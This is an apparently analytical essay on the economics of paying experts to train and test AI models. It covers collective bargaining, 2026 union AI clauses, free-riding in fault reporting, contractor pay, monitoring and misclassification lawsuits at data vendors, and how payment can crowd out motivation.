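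Wu and Sundararajan conclude that people in high-stakes work can train an AI more safely than people such as illustrators of blog posts. That should somewhat reassure an obstetrician, but the result depends on the manager being unable to observe effort, and a vendor that reviews every rubric can observe much of it. When a vendor does this, the fallback in Cullen's model is probably the better guide to her future pay.

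### What can break a joint agreement

If the two obstetricians sell together for 25 each, the developer can offer one of them 30 to leave the group. She gains 5, and the developer then buys the other's data for 10, spending 40 instead of 50. Members therefore have to commit to the group before talks begin.

Equal shares can also drive out the member with the most valuable data. Suppose one obstetrician's data is worth 80 alone, the other's 40, and the two together 100. Selling separately, they would get 30 and 10. Selling as a group, they would get 50, but an equal split would give the first obstetrician only 25, so she would be better off leaving. A split of 35 to 15 would leave each of them 5 better off than selling alone. To agree on this split, they need some estimate of what each contribution is worth. Cullen and colleagues mention this friction but leave it out of their model.

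Outsiders weaken the group but don't necessarily make it useless. Suppose a third obstetrician, perhaps in a country where doctors earn less, sells her data on her own, and all three sets together are worth 105. Her data alone is worth 80 to the developer, so the original pair's data adds 25 and they get 6.25 each. That is a quarter of what they got before she appeared, but more than the 2.50 each would get if all three sold separately. If she joined them, each would get 17.50. A vendor that recruits across borders can bypass a national association, so an association is most useful where the work requires something local, such as a licence to practise or knowledge of one country's law.

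The outsider may also be an organisation with an archive. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content company competing for users with an AI platform. The company first decides what share s of its data to give the platform. The platform then buys an amount x of data from outside experts, up to a total of 1. A user stays with the company only if the platform got the answer from neither source, which happens with probability (1 − s)(1 − x).

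In their example, the whole set of users is worth 1 to either side, and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. The company pays the platform to take its data, at 0.1 for all of it. If the company shares nothing, the platform spends 0.32 on experts and wins every user, leaving the company with 0. If the company shares 68%, only 32% of users are left to win. Expert data then costs as much as it brings in, so the platform stops buying it. The company keeps users worth 0.32, pays the platform 0.068 and ends up with 0.252.

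The experts can therefore lose all the work if they raise their price slightly. With the other numbers unchanged, Taitler and colleagues' formulas imply that the platform hires experts only if the full set costs 0.275 or less. At 0.27 it buys 55% of its data from them, and at 0.28 it buys none. Real demand is unlikely to drop so abruptly. The model assumes that the platform must accept whatever the company offers and that archive and expert data are interchangeable, but a hospital's old notes rarely contain the reasoning an obstetrician would put in a rubric. Still, a group of experts setting its price needs to know who else holds similar material.

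Data the developer already owns weakens the group's bargaining position as an expert outside the group would, except that the data can never be brought in. If the developer bought permanent rights to one obstetrician's data last year, it already has its 80, and the group is bargaining over the remaining 20. The group can still withhold new knowledge. In an extension of Wu and Sundararajan's model, the AI deteriorates when nobody updates it, which makes an employer more likely to keep the worker. Medicine changes often enough that withholding new knowledge gives the group some bargaining power.

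Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. US law generally allows employees to bargain through a union, but it can treat independent contractors who agree on a price as businesses fixing prices, and many experts work for vendors as contractors. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may stop people from organising. It proposes that regulators publish a "safe harbor", a description of joint ventures that would not break the law, and suggests that US states could protect some arrangements themselves. It also acknowledges that a "labor cartel" could harm markets. In the European Union, guidelines from 2022 allow some self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively over working conditions, though it is less clear that the price of training data counts as a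 working condition. A programme that wants to negotiate with a group of contractors should get legal advice before the contractors start comparing prices.

### What actors and writers obtained in 2026

Hollywood's unions were already organised when AI arrived, but they have won little control over AI training. After the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told members that the courts were still deciding the legal questions around training, and that the union could return to the subject if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

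Writers entered the 2026 Writers Guild of America (WGA) talks hoping for a way to be paid when studios license their work to AI companies, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. The deal instead requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, according to the WGA's summary. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers, but the agreement sets no rate and doesn't require the company to pay anything. In April, 90.38% of those voting approved it (WGA, 2026).

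Actors obtained a very similar clause. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer must give notice when an unaffiliated company pays it for performances to train a publicly available system. A studio that trained its own model on its own films would not have to notify anyone under this clause.

They did much better on digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of particular performers. A producer that uses a replica it didn't create must now pay at least a performer's daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would have earned them. From July 2027, new productions will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves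 the new owner and the new owner accepts those protections in writing.

The difference between the two sets of terms makes sense if the price depends on how easily a contribution can be replaced. A studio can't replicate one actor from footage of another, so each actor has leverage alone. One performance among thousands hardly matters for training a general model, so actors would need to refuse together. But the studios already hold the films, so if talks over training fail, the union can withhold only its members' future work. In Cullen's model of collective ownership, the buyer also loses access to the old data if talks fail.

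One clause comes close to that. During a strike, producers may not use an actor's replica if the use requires her consent and she could have refused to work. This keeps producers from falling back on AI when it would weaken the actors most. A group of experts could ask for a similar clause, such as one that stops a developer from using their rubrics in new training runs during a dispute.

The actors' deal passed with 91.42% of returned ballots, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms. Both agreements run until mid-2030, a year longer than usual, which is a long time to leave the price of training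 data unsettled. Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026) reports that the union's members also ratified four-year contracts for television animation in October.

People who label data for AI companies have begun to organise too. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, for instance, campaigns mainly on pay and working conditions. Those are easier to demand than ownership, because a vendor can improve them without giving up rights to the data.

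### Terms a programme can offer

Under a licence, the expert keeps ownership and the developer pays for stated uses, such as training one generation of a model. This suits the obstetrician with the unpublished operation, because nobody can undercut her and she can charge again when the licence ends. It does much less for the 3,000 who share common knowledge, since each would sell separately and they could undercut each other. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions, and The Hamilton Project has published a similar proposal against "expertise theft". If such legal rights belong only to individuals, they too will mostly help people whose expertise is rare.

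Limiting how the developer may use an expert's contribution can directly reduce her expected loss, and may cost the developer less than compensating her for it. An obstetrician may be happy to supply test cases that reveal dangerous advice but unwilling to train a product that replaces her. If the developer only wants the tests, it gives up little by promising to use her cases only for testing. The actors' rule on transfers is worth copying, because a data vendor's promise is of little use if its client never made the same one. The expert can't inspect a training run herself, so the contract should also name someone who can.

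Royalties let experts share in a success that nobody could price at the start. But it is hard to decide whose work earned the money, and Wu and Sundararajan point to both attribution and transaction costs as obstacles to giving workers part-ownership of what they help to build. An intuitive formula pays each expert according to how much worse the model would be without her data. In the first example, this credits each obstetrician with 20 out of 100. If their data were perfect substitutes, it would credit both with nothing, however much the developer earned. A programme can avoid this by setting aside a fixed share of revenue for all contributors before dividing it among them.

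The ratings in Song's experiment suggest that a right of withdrawal appeals to people who worry about losing control. Developers can easily honour it for rubrics, reference answers and test questions. Removing the influence of data from a model already trained on it is much harder, so developers can honestly promise withdrawal only from future training runs. The right is a weak source of income because it is the same right that individual ownership gives workers in Cullen's model, and one doctor's withdrawal changes little if her colleagues' records remain.

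Joint negotiation is the only one of these terms that raises the price of knowledge many experts share, and it requires the most from a developer. In return, the developer can expect experts to withhold less, which is worth paying for if the programme depends on knowledge they could easily keep to themselves. The programme could ask a professional society or elected representatives to agree on the size of the shared fund, the permitted uses and a way of settling disputes before anyone starts work. It should then offer the same terms to experts outside the group, since a cheaper contract for them would undo the agreement. Experts with rare knowledge will probably also want their own licence, and granting one gives them less reason to leave.

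## Free-riding when many people could do the same work

When 3,000 obstetricians each decide alone, they supply more training work than they would choose as a group. The same kind of reasoning leads them to supply too little oversight work. Suppose ten obstetricians at one hospital use the same medical model, and all have seen it give the same bad advice about labetalol. A useful report takes an hour, which each values at $80. A repair would save each of them $400 worth of time checking the model's answers, or $4,000 for the group. Whoever writes the report bears the whole cost but gets the same benefit as the others, so each would prefer that a colleague write it.

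*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) cites the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion that a larger group falls further short of the ideal amount of a shared good and is less likely to obtain any of it. The harm from free-riding depends on whether every extra hour of work helps, as in a search for unknown faults, or one person's hour is enough, as in reporting a fault that everyone has seen.

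### When every extra hour helps

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) set out what became the standard model of voluntary giving. Each person divides what she has between herself and a public good, taking other people's contributions as given. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only her own.

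Suppose each obstetrician has 10 spare hours a month. She wants the total time spent testing the model to equal 20% of her own spare hours plus whatever her colleagues give. Alone, she would give 2 hours. If her colleagues already give 2 hours, she wants a total of 0.2 × (10 + 2) = 2.4, so she adds only 24 minutes. When n identical obstetricians all follow this rule, the total G satisfies

G = 0.2 × (10 + G(n − 1)/n)

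Ten obstetricians give about 2.4 hours in total, or roughly 15 minutes each. With the simplest preferences that produce this rule, if they were deciding together they would choose 2 hours each, or 20 in total. A hundred obstetricians would give 2.5 hours in total, when 200 would be best for them as a group. The shortfall grows with the size of the group, as Olson said, but the total hours given never fall.

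The model also implies that outside help adds very little testing time. If the hospital orders each of the ten to spend 10 minutes a month on testing, each cuts her voluntary time by 10 minutes and the total stays the same. If the developer pays an outsider for an hour of testing, the obstetricians cut back so much that the total rises by less than two minutes. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this kind of complete displacement among the model's surprises.

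Real donors don't behave as this model predicts. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the model makes the share of people who contribute shrink towards zero as the group grows, which is hard to reconcile with any large charity. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) amended the model so that people enjoy a "warm glow" from their own gift as well as caring about the total. The warm glow is S in the participation condition, the satisfaction of helping.

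Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, measured the two motives separately. They paired each participant with a child whose house had been badly damaged by fire, and let the participant give money for the child's books through the American Red Cross. The researchers were the only other donors. When they took a dollar from the participant's budget and gave it to the child, the participant's gift fell by 97 cents if the researchers' contribution was low and by 82 cents if it was high. The smaller fall is evidence of warm glow, but they estimated that warm glow was, on average, less than a twentieth as strong as concern for the child.

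Each participant, though, could see that a particular child would have fewer books without her gift. In Andreoni's amended model, warm glow matters more as other people give more, because one more gift then changes the outcome less. A programme with thousands of testers therefore depends heavily on them enjoying the work for its own sake, while one with a few testers can also appeal to the difference each of them makes.

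### When one report is enough

A second identical report about labetalol adds almost nothing. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide the benefit for everyone. Let b be what each obstetrician gains from the repair and c what she loses by writing the report. If she writes it, she gets b − c. Otherwise, she gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 writes it and nothing if none does.

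Suppose they can't talk to one another and each reports with probability p. The chance that none of the others reports is (1 − p)^(n−1). An obstetrician will leave her decision to chance only if reporting and waiting are worth the same to her:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, so

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The fault goes unreported if all n of them wait, which happens with probability

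(1 − p)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

In the example, c/b is 80/400, or 0.2:

| Obstetricians who know of the fault | Chance that each reports it | Chance that nobody does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

The risk levels off at c/b, so in a large group the effort of reporting matters much more than the exact number of people. If a form that fills in the prompt and answer cuts the work from an hour to 15 minutes, c/b falls to 0.05. Ten obstetricians would then leave the fault unreported 3.6% of the time, slightly less often than two obstetricians would if reporting took an hour.

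The benefit in the formula is the expert's own, however serious the fault is for patients. If the repair were worth only $40 to each obstetrician, even an obstetrician who knew that nobody else would report the fault would lose $40 by spending the hour on a report. Changing the size of the group can't solve that, so the developer would have to pay her for the report or give her some other reason to write it.

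Leaving the decision to chance is also wasteful. Each of the ten can expect $320, the same as if all of them had written the report. If they agree that one person will do it, she gets $320 and the other nine get $400. As long as she believes the others will leave it to her, she has no reason to break the agreement, because she would lose the $320. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) explains in *Yes, I'll do it* that the game with n players has n equilibria of this kind, one for each possible volunteer. The group's difficulty is settling on one of them, which a manager can do by picking someone from a list of names.

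### Experiments find more volunteers than the formula

Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once for real money, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. A volunteer paid €5 or €8 to give everyone in the group €10. When volunteering cost €5, the formula predicts that about 5% of people in groups of 15 and fewer than 1% in a group of 100 will volunteer, but 20% and 21% did. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but groups of three had one only 67% of the time when volunteering cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8.

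Even when people play the game repeatedly, their behaviour only partly matches the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were more likely to have a volunteer, contrary to the prediction, according to Kopányi-Peuker's review of the experiment.

The evidence closest to AI work comes from a German-language online labour market. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people to label hate speech in user comments, at €0.90 for 30 comments. They then offered every member of a team another €0.90 if at least one of them labelled 30 more. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Enjoyment of labelling does not fully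 explain this, because when the researchers offered other workers the extra batch, only 27% accepted without a bonus, compared with 68% when each worker's bonus depended only on their own decision.

In a follow-up, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some workers that nobody would use the extra labels. Of these workers, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30, a gap that would be surprising if team size made no difference. Among workers told that the labels mattered, the rates were 73% and 64%, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that a purpose makes people think less about free-riding. This is plausible, but with only 338 people in the follow-up, the difference between the two gaps is too small to establish it.

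Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they expected someone else to. The formula implies the reverse, and the result may mean that people don't want to be the one who shirks. But the researchers did not vary these expectations at random, so it may instead be that helpful people assume others are helpful too. Even so, an appeal complaining that nobody reports faults could easily backfire.

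Bergstrom and colleagues looked for people who want to do a good deed themselves even when someone else would do it. They gave everyone in a group $10 except one unlucky member, then let the others volunteer to give up some of their money for that person. Only the first volunteer had to pay, so anyone who chose to volunteer at the earliest possible moment was competing to be the one who helped. When the cost was $1 and volunteers stayed anonymous, 22% of participants did this, compared with 15% when the cost was $4.

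With 15% of people like that, a group of ten would contain at least one about 80% of the time, and a group of 30 more than 99% of the time. So if a large community of experts can all see an obvious fault and report it with little effort, someone probably will. However, half of Hillenbrand's team of 300 were prepared to do work that required one person, and experts' time costs much more. Volunteers also can't cover everything when a programme needs each of 5,000 answers reviewed. The main result of free-riding in expert oversight will therefore probably be duplicate reports of obvious faults and none of the tedious ones, more than a complete lack of reports.

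### When Chinese Wikipedia lost many of its editors

In October 2005, China's government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on the mainland. Editors in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore could still use it, but lost many of their readers and fellow editors through no choice of their own. Zhang and Zhu (2011) treated this as a natural experiment in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* and compared the unblocked editors' contributions before and after the block.

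The standard model predicts that people will do more when others drop out. In the example with 10 spare hours, cutting the group from ten obstetricians to five would raise each one's testing time from 15 minutes to 29. But on Wikipedia, the remaining editors reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. Zhang and Zhu attribute this to social benefits that increase with both a person's contributions and group size. In a larger community, more people read an editor's work, thank her and argue with her. Editors who seemed to care more about this social side reduced their contributions more.

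The block changed several things, so the 42.8% doesn't measure the value of an audience alone. Fewer editors also meant fewer new articles to correct and fewer discussions to join, and some of those who remained may have doubted that the project would last. These effects can also make work less attractive when fellow contributors leave, and the standard model omits all of them.

This suggests that an oversight programme should make only a few people responsible for each report but let many read it. One obstetrician can be responsible for the labetalol fault while hundreds of others see her report and the developer's repair. A contractor who sends her work to an unnamed client has almost no audience, so whatever kept Wikipedia's editors contributing does little to motivate her. Even if the developer has to keep a dangerous prompt secret, it can usually send the programme's experts a short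 account of the fault.

### Naming one person for each item

The best field evidence for assigning responsibility comes from software. Engineers at Meta must have a colleague review each code change, and they sometimes send the request to a whole team. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on such requests from 12,500 engineers. For half of these engineers, the system also picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the change to that person. Changes from this half spent 11.6% less time in review.

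Reviewers didn't seem to rush, since the time they spent looking at each change didn't differ significantly. One engineer worried that the assigned reviews would delay others, but changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before. The experiment measured speed, not how many faults reviewers found. The reviewers were also employees who would probably have reviewed most of the changes eventually, whereas an obstetrician might never report a fault. Naming someone could therefore make a larger difference for her, though nobody has shown that it does.

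The person named must be suitable. In an earlier trial with 28,000 engineers, Rigby and colleagues moved less busy reviewers up the list of suggestions. Engineers often skipped the top-ranked reviewer when that person had time but lacked the right experience, and the share of changes for which they chose the top name fell from 30% to 20%. A programme should first identify everyone competent to judge an item, then spread the work among them. Choosing at random from the three best experts, as Meta did, prevents the best one from receiving every item.

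At the hospital, one obstetrician could be responsible for all faults in obstetric drug advice this month. The other nine would each take a minute to send her a screenshot of any fault they found, and she would spend the hour needed to turn it into a report. They would also have to free up time for her to do this. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that moving resources between people who already contribute leaves the supply of a public good unchanged, but moving them from non-contributors to a contributor can benefit everyone. If each of the nine takes over 20 minutes of her clinic, she gains three hours. In the example with 10 spare hours, she would choose to spend only about 36 minutes of those three hours on testing, so the department should give her the time on condition that she uses it for the reports.

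It is sensible to have a backup for when she is ill, but this can bring the dilemma back. If a colleague automatically takes over after a week and the first obstetrician loses nothing, she can simply wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find one volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those cases the person volunteered only in the last moments. Any pay and credit for an item should therefore pass to the backup along with the work, and the deadline should be short if the fault is dangerous.

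Group size matters much less once each item has an owner. Keeping groups small makes the most sense when the programme can't assign work in advance, such as when several experts come across the same unexpected answer. Even then, the experiments provide only mixed support for it. Small groups do reduce duplication, and their members can more easily agree on who will act.

### Telling experts what their work adds

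Reminding contributors that they are not interchangeable can increase their contributions. Researchers tested this on MovieLens, a site that recommends films from members' ratings. The site had 80,000 registered users, about 7,000 of them active in the previous six months, according to the University of Michigan's *Online, social loafers become productive when given a challenge*. 1Cademy's *Conclusions on Using Social Psychology to Motivate Online Contributions*, a set of study notes on the research, reports that emails stressing what a member could uniquely contribute increased ratings more than emails stressing what members had in common or how ratings would help.

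An obstetrician could get a similar message: "You are one of two people here who have treated asthma in a twin pregnancy." The message has to be true. In testing, she has more reason to report a fault if she believes nobody else will. But in training work, feeling unique gives her more reason to refuse or hold back. A developer may therefore want its testers to feel irreplaceable and its rubric writers to feel replaceable, and experts who do both jobs will notice the inconsistency.

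In a second MovieLens experiment, members with a group goal rated more films than those with individual goals, contrary to the researchers' initial theory. This is consistent with Meta's result because every extra rating improved the recommendations, so members could all contribute at once, whereas a code change mainly needs one reviewer to start. When a programme needs broad coverage, such as 1,000 test questions across all of obstetrics, it could set a shared target and still give each topic an owner.

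There is weaker evidence for showing contributors who benefits from their work. The emails about benefits were less effective than those about uniqueness, and Hillenbrand's workers in teams of three volunteered at almost the same rate whether or not anyone would use their labels. But in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009) told MovieLens users how their "net benefit" from the site compared with the average, and those who learned they were above average then mainly did things that helped others. This suggests showing an obstetrician how much she has gained from colleagues' reports, perhaps with a list of the repairs that affected her own patients.

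Telling people how their output compares with others' is riskier. When Chen and colleagues told users how many films the median member had rated, those below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530%, while those above it cut theirs by 62%. Total output can still fall after such a change, because the most active people contribute so much more to begin with. If ten obstetricians each wrote 2 reports a year and ten others each wrote 50, the same percentages would add 106 reports from the first group and remove 310 from the second. Since volunteer projects often depend on a few very active people, a programme should be wary of telling them that they do more than their share.

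### How paid training work draws experts away

Because of the competition externality, experts may do more paid training work than they want as a group, even as they file too few unpaid fault reports. A developer that easily fills its rubric-writing jobs may therefore conclude that experts are plentiful, even though dangerous answers are going unreported.

Experts also have to split their hours between the two kinds of work. Before the vendor arrived, an hour spent on the labetalol report cost the obstetrician $80. If she can now earn $150 by spending that hour writing rubrics, the report costs her $150. The repair is still worth $400 to her, so c/b rises from 0.2 to 0.375, and the chance that nobody in the group of ten reports the fault doubles from 17% to 34%. A developer that hires experts to make its model more capable can therefore discourage the same people from checking it, unless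 it pays for the checking too.

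## Setting pay and working conditions

The $150 an hour that draws the obstetrician away from her fault report is invented but realistic. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that AI training pays up to $150 an hour, and sometimes more. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes vendors recruiting professionals for $100 or more. Monthly earnings at such a rate depend on how many hours the vendor has to offer, and vendors seldom promise any.

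### Advertised rates and actual earnings

*Human Labor Behind AI*, a conference paper, analysed 223 Mercor job postings collected on 7 December 2025, which offered an average of $74 an hour. Headlines tend to give higher figures, as in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites recruiters' advertised rates from a Bloomberg report.

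| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest rate in a headline | $1,000 | Reported ceiling, February 2026 |
| Attorney | $400 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Average of 223 Mercor postings | $74 | Advertised, December 2025 |
| Tagging Instagram videos | $21, then $16 | Actual pay, November 2025 |

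The last row comes from Dzieza. About 5,000 people were tagging videos for Meta through Mercor when the project ended. The company then invited them to do the same job for 24% less pay. Little of that work needs a domain expert, but it counts towards the same company totals.

Those totals suggest that typical earnings are modest. Mercor's contractors average roughly $133 a day, based on figures in a New York Times report that The Star reprinted in August 2026. That is less than two hours' work at $74 an hour, or more than six at $21. The actual mix of pay rates is unknown, because the average across job postings gives a posting for one physicist the same weight as one for thousands of video taggers. A contractor who earned $133 every day of the year would make about $48,700, without paid leave or health insurance.

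The market has grown quickly. Mercor paid out over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and over $4 million a day nine months later. Domain experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but it is hard to tell from a vendor's list of registered experts how many have work. Dzieza interviewed a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who applied for dozens of jobs and got three, and a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

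Bianet describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who train AI in their spare time. Most of them can probably see that refusing would change little. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off car journalist who critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor, said of stopping, "would that stop it? The answer is no" (The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Futurism). In terms of the participation condition, he is saying that his *a* is zero.

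### Why projects stop without warning

Much of the instability comes from how developers train models. Dzieza's sources describe a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for data. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they have produced a batch. Work then stops while the developer tests whether the batch helped. The developer may then ask for slightly different data, or only for organic chemists, or for nothing more. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original quote is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

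Contractors cost the vendor nothing while they wait for work, so the vendor has a reason to recruit more of them than it needs. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that every vendor arranges things so that "they don't really make promises to people".

Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for an apartment deposit. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a project that was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months but gave her 10 hours a week for two weeks, about an eighth of the total. According to an extract in Longreads (2026), Fowler had seven projects on four platforms from February to April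 2026.

An obstetrician who planned on 160 hours at $150 an hour would expect to earn $24,000. If she is given only an eighth of those hours, she earns $3,000, and she may have turned down clinic shifts to keep the time free. A programme that recruits doctors with a high hourly rate and then gives them so few hours should expect them to weigh its second offer differently from its first.

### What targets, monitoring and secrecy do to the work

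Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose as projects went on, while the pay and the time allowed for each task fell. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. A retail expert's target time for one task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers and can mark time as "unproductive", which the company can then deduct from their pay. Chris, a television producer, noticed that people who admitted going over the time target on a difficult task were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching the program off while he read instructions, and if he ran over the target, he stopped the timer and kept working unpaid.

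Unpaid time can cancel most of the benefit of a high hourly rate. If the obstetrician is paid $150 an hour for three and a half hours, she gets $525. But if the task takes her five hours, and she spends another hour and a half on instructions and waiting, she earns about $81 an hour, only $1 more than the $80 at which she values her time.

The retail expert responded to the shorter target by switching Insightful off, asking two chatbots how to write a prompt that would stump a model, and asking another whether the result sounded like AI. Vendors forbid this use of chatbots because they sell human judgement. They say they need the software to record hours accurately and prevent this kind of cheating. But she cheated because of pressure to meet the target, and the software didn't catch it. Chris's log also misled the vendor, since it showed a task that fitted the target. A manager reading such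 logs would have no reason to think the target was too short, and might shorten it again.

Monitoring also creates records that somebody can steal. After a data breach at Mercor, contractors filed class actions alleging that the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to teiss' *Mercor faces class-action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information*. If a doctor has patient files open in another window, a screenshot could also put her in breach of her duties to her patients.

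Secrecy affects pay as well as credit, because contractors bound by confidentiality can't cite their good work on one project to ask for higher pay on the next. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives developers their pricing power. It may save developers money on each contract, but it also means that experts gain little by continuing to do excellent work.

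Some of the rising difficulty is unavoidable, because a model that has learned from experts is harder to stump. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to submit one. Everyone else on the project slowed down too, and the project ended. After a year of steady work, he had none for five months. A programme that paid for each accepted task that stumped the model would have cut his income by about two-thirds while he was working just as hard. Paying him for his time would have avoided that drop.

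Many of these people carried on anyway. Katya decided the money was not worth it and applied to a coffee shop, then got a phone notification that a project had resumed. People who need the income stay, but a doctor with a full clinic can leave after one bad week, so a programme with poor conditions will probably lose its busiest specialists first. Dzieza's interviews can't show how common poor conditions are, because the workers were not a random sample. Some described friendly managers and interesting tasks, especially early on.

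### Vendors' replies and the classification lawsuits

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. The company says contractors choose when and how much to work, and that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change.

This arrangement can work well for someone with a salary elsewhere. But being free to turn down work is little help when none is available, and some of the contractors' expectations had a basis. Workers on the Instagram project had heard that it would run until the end of the year, but it ended in early November.

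Contractors have also sued, arguing that vendors control them so closely that they are really employees. California entitles employees to a minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks, and it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The second condition looks especially difficult for a data vendor to meet, because producing data is its business.

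Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle one such case while denying liability. The complaint alleged that the company took periodic screenshots, docked pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates, and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. A San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents employees and is seeking clients with similar claims.

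Mercor faces several suits of its own. Dzieza counted three class actions in the six months before his article appeared in March 2026. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports another, filed in Texas in May, which alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send that dispute to private arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Neither a settlement nor arbitration would produce a public ruling on whether people who train AI are employees. Until there is one, a programme that sets contractors' hours and monitors their screens is taking a legal risk, particularly in California.

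### When a small payment is worse than none

Poor conditions can drive people away from paid work, but so can the payment itself, an effect called crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions like those in IQ tests. All received the same fee for turning up, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

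| Payment for each correct answer | Average number correct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

The tiny payment lowered scores by about a fifth, while a payment ten times larger raised them by about a fifth. Tripling the larger payment did not raise scores further.

In a second experiment, pairs of high-school pupils went from door to door collecting for charity. Pairs who received no commission collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for those on a 1% commission and 219 for those on 10%, even though the researchers paid the commissions themselves. So how much pay is enough depends on the task. Few people answer test questions out of duty, but the pupils could already take pride in collecting for charity. Writing rubrics for an unnamed client is more like answering test questions, while reporting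 a dangerous answer is more like collecting for charity.

Bénabou and Tirole offer two explanations. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), they argue that an offer of payment can be bad news about a job, because the person making the offer knows more about the job than the person receiving it. For example, suppose a developer asks the obstetrician to spend an hour testing a new model. The satisfaction is worth $100 to her if the work is interesting and $20 if it is tedious. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is interesting, so she expects satisfaction worth $84. That is more than her hour is worth to her, so she volunteers.

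Now the developer offers her $30. She wonders why it needs to pay, and lowers her estimate of the chance that the work is interesting to 20%. Her expected satisfaction falls to $36, for a total of $66 with the payment, so she declines. She would accept $45 if the higher offer did not make her more suspicious.

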